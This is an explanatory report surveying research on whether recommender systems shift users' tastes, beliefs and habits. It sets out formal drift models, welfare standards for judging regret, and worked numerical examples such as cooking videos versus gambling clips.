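# Can a recommender change what its users prefer, and when do they go on regretting it?

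## What it means to change a preference, and to regret the result

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos in a TikTok feed, the posts on X, or the rows of films on Netflix. Early recommenders, in the 1990s, helped people choose among more articles and songs than they could sort by hand. Today they run on very large platforms, and many people spend hours a day using them. What people see can change what they later want, so a recommender that predicts a user's preferences may also be changing those preferences.

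Researchers ask whether a recommender can steer a user, and whether she ends up worse off in her own judgment. Steering means choosing items in a way that moves her tastes, beliefs, habits or viewing toward some target, whether or not anybody intends it. The two answers can differ, because a user can pick up a new taste from a feed and be glad of it, or lose every evening to a feed while her tastes stay the same.

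### How a recommender works

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes how a platform usually chooses what to show a user. The platform starts with everything it could show, which may be billions of items, and removes whatever breaks its rules. A fast, shallow search then picks out candidates the user might like, and a ranking model scores each one. A last pass adjusts the order for other goals, such as variety, because a monotonous feed can hold users' attention in the short term but tire them over months.

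Most of what matters here happens in the score. X, formerly Twitter, has published the structure of its For You feed, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* goes through the ranking step. For each post the model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, linger over it or watch more than half of its video, and also how likely she is to mute, block or report. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

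score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In an invented example, a recommender gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −20. A post with a 0.10 probability of a like, 0.02 of a reply and 0.01 of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10. Doubling the weight on replies would triple that score, even though nothing about the post or the user has changed.

Whether the user responds or scrolls past, the system records her behaviour and uses it to make its next predictions. It repeats this loop of predicting, ranking, observing and updating. X reports in its documentation, as of May 2026, that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and relies on a model that draws on the user's engagement history.

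Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, session length or return visits. Platforms usually try to raise it, mainly to make money. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that these figures represent attention a company can sell to advertisers. Moehring and colleagues add that longer use yields more data for targeting ads, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains. Companies may publicize even small gains. Meta said on its second-quarter earnings call that an update to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026).

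Engagement is also easy to measure. Clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds, while no log records whether a user was glad a month later that she watched. But clicks are a skewed sample of what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they over-represent quick, emotional reactions. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to the line of what Facebook allows, even when they tell the company afterwards that they don't like it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults designed news feeds around stated values, and their comments suggested that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms, not because they reflect what users value.

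### Three changes that look the same in the logs

Call everything about a user that determines, at a given moment, how she responds to an item her type. It includes her tastes, her beliefs and her habits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use nearly the same idea under the name "cognitive state" and write it θ. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, treat the user and the recommender as two systems that feed into each other. In simplified form, if aₜ is the item on her screen at time t and yₜ is her response, then

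yₜ = g(θₜ, aₜ) and θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

The function g turns her type into a click or a number of seconds watched, and f describes how the item affects her type. The platform records y, but neither it nor an outside researcher with its logs has direct access to θ.

Suppose a user in those logs gave a fifth of her viewing to gambling clips in January and four fifths in June. She may have undergone a preference shift in the strict sense, meaning that she now gets a lot out of the same clips she used to get little out of, without having learned anything new about them.

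A user's choices may also change because her beliefs changed, even though her taste did not. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer for whom every good has a fixed true value that she doesn't know. She estimates these values from experience, in effect by running a regression of her past enjoyment on what she consumed, and chooses according to her estimates. The feed can still influence her choices because it determines what she experiences. Suppose she overrates cooking by 0.1 and underrates music by 0.1, and the platform serves only clips that mix the two in equal parts. The errors cancel, so each clip is on average as enjoyable as she expected, and she corrects neither estimate however many she watches. Clips of only cooking or only music would correct her estimates fastest.

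Habit and practice can also raise viewing without changing taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) attributed the fact that people want more good music the more they hear to "consumption capital". With practice, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the listener seeks more of it even though her utility function hasn't changed. The economist Alfred Marshall had earlier attributed the pattern to a change in taste. A toy example from Dean and colleagues involves neither taste nor skill. A viewer's attention span halves at every step, the quality of the current video adds to it, and her watch time is quality times attention. If quality halves permanently, watch time eventually falls by three quarters, though what she likes stays the same.

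The remaining possibility is that nothing in her changed and the system found a taste she already had. In the model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper on an experiment at Netflix, a weak recommender often falls back on a popular title, while a better one more often finds the title that suits the viewer best, which raises engagement. Dean and colleagues leave such models out of their survey because only the system's estimate of the viewer changes. A steady estimate does not show that the viewer's taste is steady, either. *Textual User Taste* (2026) reports that written taste profiles for a recommender were almost identical a week later, with a cosine similarity of 0.955 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But about 94% of the inputs had not changed either, and the test did not cover users whose preferences had changed.

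If the system only found a taste the user already had, she should respond to any given gambling clip in June as she did in January, even though she now sees more of them. An experimenter could test this by showing her the same set of clips at both dates. A change in taste is harder to distinguish from a change in belief, because either can alter her response to the same clip. Telling them apart requires evidence about what she expected from the clip and what she then got out of it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

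Whether a recommender has changed a preference depends partly on how the word is defined. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process that produces liking or disliking, including automatic ones, so a new habit could count as a new preference. The narrower sense, in which a preference is a taste, is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Accurate information can correct a false belief, and a different screen layout may break a habit, but neither necessarily changes a taste.

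### Which preferences count

Economists long avoided much of this question by treating tastes as fixed. Stigler and Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that this assumption explains more behaviour than the alternative, though they didn't claim to prove it. Their reason was that an economist who attributes someone's behaviour to a change in taste has usually stopped looking for an explanation.

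Judgments about welfare rely heavily on the assumption that preferences are stable. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, observes that welfare economics can't do without tastes, because it judges arrangements by how they balance people's preferences. If a person's preferences stay the same, they provide a single standard for judging her welfare, and her choices are at least some evidence of what is good for her. Stigler and Becker followed this reasoning to the uncomfortable conclusion that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than he would be if somebody kept the drug from him. Once a feed can change preferences, that kind of inference fails, and anyone who wants to say whether a user gained or lost must first specify which preferences they are judging by.

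A welfare standard specifies which of a user's preferences to judge by. One standard uses the preferences she had before the system began to affect her. This guards against a system that talks her into things, but it also holds her to views she may have had good reason to drop. Another judges the whole history by her later preferences, which gives credit to any influence that succeeded in changing them. A third judges each moment by her preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders built on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize reward over time, implicitly use this third standard when the reward is clicks, since each click reflects the user's preferences when she makes it.

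Under a reflective standard, the preferences that count are those a user would endorse after thinking it over. Franklin and colleagues call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. They argue that choosing the usual conditions for ideal reflection (full information, no pressure, plenty of time) already assumes which states of mind should count, and some people feel that their true preferences come out in their more emotional moments.

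Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that looks wrong or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only policy it allows. Some proposals, such as *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limit how far and how fast a system may change anyone's preferences, but such a limit still needs a baseline from which to measure change.

### Kinds of regret

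User regret is the gap, under a stated welfare standard, between what the user got and the best alternative she had. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, who study suggestions for outings, write the regret of recommending activity k as

Rₖ = maxⱼ Uⱼ − Uₖ

where U is the enjoyment of an activity minus the cost of getting there, and j runs over everything available. A lot hangs on "available". Their formula uses the best activity in the whole set, while their verbal account compares the recommendation with the best the person would have found on her own, which may be a good deal worse. The same feed can look bad on the stricter comparison and perfectly fine on the other.

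Felt regret is what users say when asked whether they wish they had spent their time differently. Platforms ask related questions in surveys, such as whether an item was worth the user's time. The answers don't always follow behaviour closely. *Compass* (2026) tested a feed that prompts people to reflect as they scroll. Its users spent 58.7% of their watch time on content they had said they wanted more of, compared with 21.0% in the comparison group. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant. Felt regret is therefore fairly rough evidence about user regret.

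Learning regret is a misleading name for a machine learning measure of how much reward an algorithm lost compared with the best fixed strategy. If the reward is watch time, and a user watches each gambling clip for 60 seconds and each cooking video for 40, an algorithm that always plays gambling clips has a learning regret of zero, even if she regrets watching them.

The literature has no single definition of regret that lasts. A working definition is that regret is persistent if its average per period stays above zero however long the user keeps using the system. If rₜ is the user's regret in period t, the average (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T must not approach zero as T grows. The closest formal measure is the long-run average reward that Carroll and colleagues use to compare policies over very long horizons. Averaging keeps early losses from counting as persistent regret. If a user sits through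 fifty bad clips before the feed matches her tastes, that loss, averaged over all the clips she watches, shrinks the longer she stays. The definition doesn't require a change in taste. A user whose impulses decide how long she watches, as in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), could have persistent regret even if her tastes stayed the same.

### Cooking videos and gambling clips

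Suppose a user values a cooking video at 0.8 and a gambling clip at 0.2. Both are available, but the feed shows her only gambling clips. Over the first 100 clips, her values drift at a steady pace until they have swapped, with cooking at 0.2 and gambling at 0.8. They then stay there for the rest of the 10,000 clips she watches.

| Welfare standard | Eventual loss per clip | Total loss over 10,000 clips | Persistent regret? |
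|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.6 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Preferences at each moment | 0 | about 15 | No |
| Later preferences | 0 | 0 | No |
| Reflective, if she endorses her old values | 0.6 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Reflective, if she endorses her new values | 0 | 0 | No |

By her initial preferences, each clip gives her 0.2 where a cooking video would have given her 0.8, so she loses 0.6 per clip indefinitely. By her later preferences, the clips were worth 0.8 all along and she loses nothing. If we judge each moment by the preferences she has then, the gap starts at 0.6 and closes around the fiftieth clip, when both values pass 0.5. The total loss is about ½ × 50 × 0.6 = 15, or 0.0015 per clip over the whole run, and this average keeps falling as the run continues. If we use the values she endorses on reflection, the loss is either 0.6 per clip or zero, depending on which values those are.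 In a survey at the end, she would probably report no regret. That agrees with her later preferences, but it is no argument against her initial ones, because the feed shaped the preferences she answers with.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which row is right. If the gambling clips were music theory lessons and every number stayed the same, few people would insist that she loses 0.6 per lesson for ever; they would say she had learned to like something. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example in which a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can look welcome if the story is different, even though the mathematics is the same. They call such cases normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under all the preferences the person could come to have. Franklin and colleagues suggest that one difference may be how the preference formed.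 People have preferences about that too, and someone may be content with a taste she got by learning but object to the same taste if it came from a process she was unaware of.

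## A model of tastes that drift toward what is shown

The cooking and gambling example assumed that the user's values would drift. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) derive the drift from the rule that a user's tastes move toward content she sees and likes, and away from content she sees and dislikes. The rule comes from earlier work on polarisation, in which everybody sees the same media. Dean and Morgenstern apply it to a feed that picks items for each user separately.

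### The update rule

The model represents a user's tastes as an arrow p and each item as an arrow q, both of length one. An arrow's direction stands for a mixture of attributes, such as genre and theme. The user's liking for an item is the inner product ⟨p, q⟩, which for arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the item matches the user's tastes exactly, 0 if the arrows are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many real recommenders also score items with an inner product. In the model, the platform observes the user's liking as a rating or as watch time.

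After she sees item q, her tastes become

pₜ₊₁ ∝ pₜ + η⟨pₜ, q⟩q

where ∝ means that we rescale the result to length one, and the step size η measures how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, the inner product is positive and the rule adds some of q to her tastes. If she dislikes it, the rule subtracts some.

Take η = 0.5 and an item 60 degrees from her tastes. The part of p that lies along q is 0.5, and the part at right angles to q is 0.87. The update multiplies the first part by 1.5 and leaves the second alone, so the tangent of the angle, which is the second part divided by the first, shrinks by a factor of 1.5. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio. The angle falls to about 49 degrees, then to 38. In general, tan θₜ = tan θ₀ / (1 + η)ᵗ. (Dean and Morgenstern state this in squared cosines. The exponent printed in their first proposition is too small by a factor of two, but their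 proof has it right.)

| Times shown | Angle, item starts at 60° | Liking | Angle, item starts at 120° | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 | 120° | −0.50 |
| 1 | 49° | 0.65 | 131° | −0.65 |
| 2 | 38° | 0.79 | 142° | −0.79 |
| 3 | 27° | 0.89 | 153° | −0.89 |
| 5 | 13° | 0.97 | 167° | −0.97 |
| 10 | 2° | 1.00 | 178° | −1.00 |

If an item starts more than 90 degrees from her tastes, showing it repeatedly turns them away until they point almost exactly opposite to it. Repeatedly showing her something she mildly dislikes therefore makes her detest it. At exactly 90 degrees she is indifferent to the item, and her tastes don't move.

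Dean and Morgenstern also consider a user who becomes less impressionable with time, whose step size shrinks roughly as 1/t. Her tastes reach the same place more slowly. In one version, the tangent of the angle between her tastes and the item after t showings is its starting value divided by t + 1, so an item that starts 60 degrees away is still about 10 degrees away after nine showings.

### Why the platform finds this easy

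Suppose the platform wants her to like each item as much as possible. The best possible score is 1, so its learning regret on each item is 1 − ⟨p, q⟩. In the example, its regret is 0.50 on the first showing, 0.35 on the second and 0.21 on the third, and the total levels off at about 1.26 even if it repeats the item thousands of times. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total is bounded for any item less than 90 degrees from her tastes. Picking a better match only lowers the bound. Even if she starts out almost indifferent to an item, at 89 degrees from it, her tastes come within 45 degrees of it after ten showings.

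A platform that doesn't know which half is the right one can find out using two items that point in broadly opposite directions, one of which she likes. It picks one at random and shows it to her for a while. If her responses sum to a positive number, it keeps that item for good, and otherwise it switches to the other. Starting with the wrong item does little damage, because moving away from it never turns her against the right one. When her responses are noisy, the learning regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of items shown. The platform can therefore do nearly as well as possible while learning little more about her than which of the two items she likes.

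The user may instead judge the item by her initial tastes, which value it at 0.5 on the thousandth showing, just as on the first. If the catalogue also holds an item 20 degrees from where she started, worth 0.94 by those tastes, she loses 0.44 per showing for as long as she keeps using the recommender, so her regret is persistent by that standard. If she is judged by her tastes at each moment, the gap closes within a few showings.

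When everyone sees the same item, this kind of drift splits the population between two opposite poles. When each user instead sees the item closest to her own tastes, users gather around the items in the catalogue, and those who share a favourite item end up alike even if they started out slightly different. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse", and it can happen without polarising anyone.

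### Keeping tastes where they began

Dean and Morgenstern then change the platform's goal to maximising ⟨pₜ, p₀⟩, the match between the user's current tastes and her original ones. Showing her the same item every time fails unless it matches her original tastes exactly, even if it is the closest item in the catalogue. If that item is 20 degrees from p₀, her tastes end up 20 degrees from where they started and stay there, and the platform's score stays about 0.06 below its maximum for every item it shows.

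A random mix can do better because pulls in different directions can cancel. Suppose one item is 30 degrees to the left of her tastes and another is 30 degrees to the right, and the platform tosses a fair coin each time to choose which to show. If she drifts a little to the left, she comes to like the left item more and the right item less, which by itself would carry her further left. But the two items also pull her back toward the middle, and at 30 degrees that pull is stronger. It stays stronger as long as the items are less than 45 degrees to either side. At 50 degrees it would be weaker, and her tastes would slide off to one side or the other.

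In general, her tastes settle along the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over the mix. This matrix records how strongly the items pull in each direction, and its dominant eigenvector is the direction of strongest total pull. The platform therefore chooses probabilities that make p₀ that direction, which it can do efficiently by convex optimisation if such probabilities exist. They exist when the set of items is "rich enough", meaning that it has items on all sides of her tastes and not too far from them.

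The guarantee has several limits. It covers only users whose step size shrinks with time. The tastes of a user who stays equally impressionable never stop moving, although they may stay close to the target if the steps are small. The proven bound is also loose. It gives no information until the number of items shown is nearly thirty times a constant that may be enormous, although the simulated users in the paper did converge. The platform also has to know the user's original tastes, which it can only measure by showing her items that change them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact responses to a varied enough set of items determine those tastes, at least locally, but they leave open the case of noisy responses.

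In the 30-degree example, her liking stays at about 0.87 per item indefinitely if the platform shows the mix, but would soon rise to nearly 1 if it repeated either item. A platform that maximises liking therefore has a reason to let her tastes move, even if it doesn't know that they can. If it does know, it could plan for the change. The model gives her no choice among items, whereas a real feed usually offers several at once.

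### Three other accounts of drift

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user's tastes can't grow without bound, because p always has length one. They can only turn toward the item or away from it. Other models of the same feedback loop reach more alarming or milder conclusions, mostly because they differ in one or two assumptions.

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, which first appeared in 2018, model a newsreader with an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single issue. Strictly this is a belief and not a taste, but the mathematics is similar. Every article takes a position a, either +1 or −1, and each headline moves her opinion from o to

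αo₀ + βo + γa

where o₀ is the opinion she started with and the three weights add up to one. The headline pulls her toward its position whether or not she agrees with it or clicks on it. Agreement affects only the click, which has probability (1 + oa)/2. The site usually shows whichever position has had the better click rate so far, and shows the other with a small probability ε.

One of their simulated readers starts with an opinion of 0.3, with α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05. If the site settles on articles in favour, their formula puts her average opinion at 0.60 in the long run. If a few chance clicks lead it to settle on articles against, her average is −0.30, on the other side of the issue from where she began. An even random mix would put it at 0.15. The site gets clicks on 77% of headlines if it settles on articles in favour and about 64% if it settles on those against,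 compared with 50% for the random mix. More randomness means less distortion and fewer clicks. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reach a similar conclusion for a recommender that wrongly assumes its users have fixed tastes. Under some conditions it still learns what they like, but the more it exploits what it has learned, the more it can polarise them.

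In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader's opinion never runs to an extreme because the weight α keeps pulling it back toward where it started. With α at zero, it would go to 0.9 or −0.9 wherever it began, and would approach the ends of the scale as ε shrank. She absorbs every headline equally, so the self-reinforcement comes entirely from the site repeating what she clicks. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the user reinforces her own tastes, even if the site repeats an item regardless of her responses.

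In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) do find runaway drift. They represent interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit. In their simulations, a click moves it one way by a fixed amount and the lack of a click moves it back by the same amount. They call interest "degenerate" if it strays arbitrarily far from where it started, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item for ever. Interest is degenerate in the weaker of their two senses if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. This condition is so weak that a plain random walk, where interest goes up or down on a coin toss, meets it without any reinforcement.

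The stronger result, that interest goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't come back, requires the effect of repeated showings not to wear off. Beyond some point, high interest must on average keep rising by at least a fixed amount per showing, and low interest must keep falling. In a simpler version of the model, interest goes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b at each showing. It grows without bound in one direction or the other when k is positive, and settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. Whether feeds make people extreme in this model therefore depends on the sign of k, which nobody has measured.

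If interest degenerates, the recommender controls only the speed. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that shows 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Interest degenerated slowest when the system picked items at random and fastest when it always picked the items in which interest was changing fastest. Standard learning algorithms fell in between. Adding a little noise to a system with perfect information about the user's interests sped up degeneration, because the noise led it to items with stronger feedback. As remedies, the researchers favour continued random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to keep reappearing forever. Their results on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, were inconclusive and depended on how they measured interest.

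*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, gives a different cause for the runaway. The system in their model gives each item a score and converts it into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. They assume that her true probability is always a little more extreme than the prediction, higher if the score is positive and lower if it is negative. For a fairly sensitive user, a score of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62% and a true probability of about 79%. Because the prediction was too low, the system raises the score. At a score of 1 it predicts 73%, but her true probability is now about 85%, so the prediction never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the vector representing the system's estimate of her tastes grows longer at every step, provided the items are varied enough.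 In their simulations, she ends up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest.

The result depends on the assumption that the system's estimate of her tastes directly affects her real tastes. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object to models built like this because the estimate can affect her only through the items she sees. They also object to models that predict unbounded interest in one kind of content, which nobody has.

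Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They picked users for whom borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, had averaged over 25% of the videos they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left a control group of the same size alone. The treated users saw less of this content than the control group, by a margin that grew over three weeks, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that the feed had been showing these people too much of it. Nobody measured their tastes, so the experiment is only weak evidence that those had drifted. If anything, it suggests they hadn't, because if the feed had taught users to want these videos, one would expect showing them fewer to reduce engagement, at least at first.

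### What psychology says about drift

Curmei and colleagues turned each of three well-known effects in psychology into an update rule that can be compared with those in the models above. None of those models was based on evidence about how people's tastes change.

The first, mere exposure, is the tendency to like things more the more often one encounters them. In a 1967 course at Oregon State University, a person came to class covered in a black bag, and the other students went from hostile to friendly. In an experiment closer to a recommender's feed, people rated the shape of made-up products, and each extra viewing raised the rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03. Written as an update rule, mere exposure moves a user's tastes a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever she sees. This agrees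 with Dean and Morgenstern about items she likes and contradicts them about items she dislikes. For example, if each showing of the table's item at 120 degrees moves her a tenth of the way toward it, she likes it by the fourth showing.

Operant conditioning gives Dean and Morgenstern's rule better support, since it includes both attraction and repulsion. But in Curmei and colleagues' version, the user moves toward an item that turns out better than her recent experience led her to expect, and away from one that turns out worse. Repeating a good item therefore attracts her only until she expects it to be good. In their simulations, a system that always picked the top-scoring item raised her interest until her expectations caught up. Then one slightly disappointing showing started a decline that ended in boredom, and the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the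 psychological literature and regard this as a possible fault in their formula. They also point out that conditioning is a theory of behaviour, so reading it as a change in preferences requires an extra assumption.

Hedonic adaptation, in which pleasure fades and people return to a baseline, works against drift. Students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later, on a 100-point scale. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in. These are short exposures, and a person can tire of one song without changing her taste in music. Still, feeds serve these kinds of thing, and in both cases repetition lowered enjoyment. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge such evidence and note that boredom produces the opposite feedback loop from the one they model.

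If mere exposure pulls a user toward an item with strength γ, and hedonic adaptation pulls her back to her starting point with strength α, the sum is exactly Rossi and colleagues' equation. If she is shown the same item forever, her taste settles γ/(α + γ) of the way toward it, which is halfway if the pulls are equal and ten elevenths of the way if exposure is ten times as strong. Curmei and colleagues prove that no mixture of their three effects makes tastes grow without limit. The psychology therefore offers some support for drift but very little for runaway drift. How far a real feed moves anyone depends on the relative strength of these pulls, which Curmei and colleagues have studied only in simulations, without data from a platform.

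In their simulations, they also tested a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just been moving, which keeps her circling through the catalogue. With mere exposure in the model, it beat an ordinary recommender on both engagement and the variety of what she watched. A platform that checked those two numbers, a common safeguard, would conclude that it had improved its feed, although it had raised both by shifting her tastes.

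### Users who push back

In all these models, the user accepts whatever the feed shows her. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds a way for her to resist. When she clicks on an item, her opinion moves as in Rossi and colleagues' model. When she skips it, the item has no direct effect, and her opinion drifts back toward its starting point. She sets a tolerance δ, and each time her opinion is at least δ from its starting point, she divides her probability of clicking by a factor κ.

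Suppose a user has no friends in the model, her opinion starts at 0.2 and her feed always recommends 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, clicking on everything would take her opinion to about 0.64. If her tolerance is 0.3, she will keep crossing it. With κ = 1.2, a clicking probability that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.15 after ten crossings and 0.02 after twenty. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this probability goes to zero with certainty whenever clicking on everything would take her past her tolerance. Her opinion then returns to 0.2.

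She keeps her opinion by effectively giving up the feed, because her clicking never recovers under this rule. Whether that is worth it depends on how much she enjoys the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh give enjoyment a weight λ and the distance from her original opinion a weight 1 − λ. If each click is worth one unit, the user in this example does better in the long run by clicking on everything when λ exceeds about 0.31. The calculation measures welfare against her initial opinion, so any change of mind counts as a loss.

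Her defence also works only if the items she skips don't affect her opinion. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the headline alone can shift her opinion, so refusing to click would protect her only by changing what the site shows next. When Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add a social network, a user who has stopped clicking still drifts toward friends who haven't, and settles somewhere between her original opinion and theirs. The platform has little reason to object to her refusals, since its overall click rate hardly changed in a simulated population of 100 with a single reactive user. A platform that occasionally tries out new recommendations may also find some closer to her own view, so that she crosses her tolerance less often and keeps clicking.

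## Menus and memory: which viewing patterns can be brought about

In the models of drift above, the recommender mostly shows one item at a time. A real feed offers several, and the user picks one. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) ask which viewing patterns a recommender can bring about when it chooses the menu, the user chooses from it, and each choice may change what she picks next. Their follow-up, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2024), relaxes several of the model's assumptions.

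The catalogue holds n items. In each round the recommender shows k of them and the user picks exactly one. Her memory vector v records the share of her past picks that went to each item. A preference model turns this memory into a score fᵢ(v) for every item, between some minimum λ and 1. She picks item i from the menu with probability

fᵢ(v) / (the sum of fⱼ(v) over all items j on the menu)

The pick then enters her memory and earns the recommender a reward, such as ad revenue. The recommender isn't given her preference model in advance. Its only feedback is what she picks and the reward from that pick. Rewards may change in any way from round to round.

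Many kinds of influence fit this description. Watching one item can raise or lower the score of another, and a user can go through phases. But items she is shown and doesn't pick have no effect on later scores, unlike the headlines in Rossi and colleagues' model. A higher score means only that she is more likely to pick the item, which could reflect a new taste, a new belief or a habit.

### Patterns within reach at every memory

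Suppose there are five kinds of clip (gambling, cooking, music, football and news), each menu holds two of them, and scores run from 0.3 to 1. A user who has never picked gambling scores it 0.3 and everything else 1. If the recommender puts gambling on every menu, she picks it 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the time, which is the highest share any choice of menus can produce. If picking gambling clips eventually reverses her scores, so that gambling has 1 and everything else 0.3, she then picks it from the same menus 1/1.3, or 77%, of the time.

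At any one memory, the recommender can produce a range of viewing patterns by mixing menus in different proportions. Agarwal and Brown call the patterns it can produce at every possible memory the "everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions", or EIRD. This report calls them the "reachable set". In the example, 23% gambling with the rest split evenly is in the set. To produce it, the recommender would show gambling on practically every menu to the new user and on about 30% of menus to the converted one. A pattern with 24% gambling is not in the set, because no mix of menus produces it for the new user.

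The 2024 paper has a quick test for whether a recommender can produce a pattern x at a given memory. It computes a "menu time" for each item,

μᵢ = k(xᵢ/fᵢ) / (x₁/f₁ + … + xₙ/fₙ)

which measures how heavily the pattern relies on having that item on the menu. An item with a menu time of 1 has to be on every menu, so the pattern is possible exactly when no μᵢ exceeds 1. If the recommender wanted the new user to spend half her picks on gambling, gambling's menu time would be 1.54, so even putting it on every menu would not be enough.

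The reachable set is a natural way to describe where a recommender can steer this user, because nothing she has watched can put the patterns in it out of reach. It is also cautious, because it contains the patterns a recommender can reliably bring about, and the recommender may be able to push her a good deal further. Suppose gambling's score rises in a straight line with its share of her memory, while the other scores fall by the same amount. If the reversal is complete only when she remembers nothing but gambling, putting gambling on every menu raises its share from 23% to 50%, where it settles. If the reversal is complete once gambling fills half her memory, the same menus raise its share to 77%, where it stays.

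The recommender has less control over any single item when the menu is larger. With ten items on the menu and the same range of scores, the two figures fall from 23% and 77% to 3% and 27%. With only one item on the menu, the recommender fully determines what the user views.

### What the recommender can guarantee

Agarwal and Brown measure learning regret against the best fixed pattern in the reachable set, chosen with hindsight. Their 2022 algorithm keeps this regret to the order of T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero, but slowly, since halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

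The algorithm starts by showing the user the items she has picked least, until her memory is nearly even across items. It then moves her memory to several nearby points and tests her at each one with menus that share an item, so that it can compare scores across menus. It uses these tests to estimate her whole preference model. After that, it repeatedly chooses a target pattern, computes which menus produce it and adjusts the target based on the rewards.

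This works only if every item keeps some minimum chance of selection. The 2022 paper requires λ to be at least k²/n, and the 2024 paper lowers this to k/n. With two-item menus and λ = 0.3, the first paper needs at least fourteen kinds of clip and the second needs seven, although a direct calculation shows that five are enough. With four kinds, at least one must make up 25% or more of her picks. If she could come to dislike any of them as much as the new user dislikes gambling, the recommender could guarantee no more than 23% for any one kind, so the reachable set would be empty.

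The 2022 algorithm must also be able to predict her behaviour at every memory from her behaviour near one of them. It can do this if her scores are polynomials of limited degree, but not if they follow a different formula past some threshold. The algorithm therefore can't handle even the user whose scores finish reversing at half her memory. The 2024 paper assumes only that preferences are smooth, meaning that a small change in memory never causes a large change in scores.

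Agarwal and Brown also prove that no algorithm can keep up with two harder benchmarks, even if it knows the preference model exactly. One is the best pattern when the user's memory is even across all items. In their proof, a user with even memory would pick equally often between items A and B on a menu. Only A gives a reward in the first half of the run, and only B does in the second, but the more she has picked A, the less she likes B. If A gets a third of her picks or less in the first half, the recommender collects at most two thirds of the benchmark's reward for that half. If A gets more than a third, she picks B at most 45% of the time in the second half, compared with 50% under the benchmark, and B's reward may turn out to be far larger than A's was. In either case, the loss can grow in proportion to T. The other benchmark is the best fixed mix of menus, and no algorithm can keep up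 with it because its later rewards may depend on a commitment the recommender had to make at the start.

### Diversity of items and of subjects

The entropy of a viewing pattern, −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ, measures its diversity and is highest when picks are spread evenly over the whole catalogue. Agarwal and Brown prove that if λ is at least Ck²/n, the reachable set contains every pattern that spreads viewing evenly over n/C items, and that mixtures of these patterns come close to every pattern of sufficiently high entropy. They see this as a reason to diversify feeds even from the platform's side, because it can be hard to draw a user back from narrow viewing.

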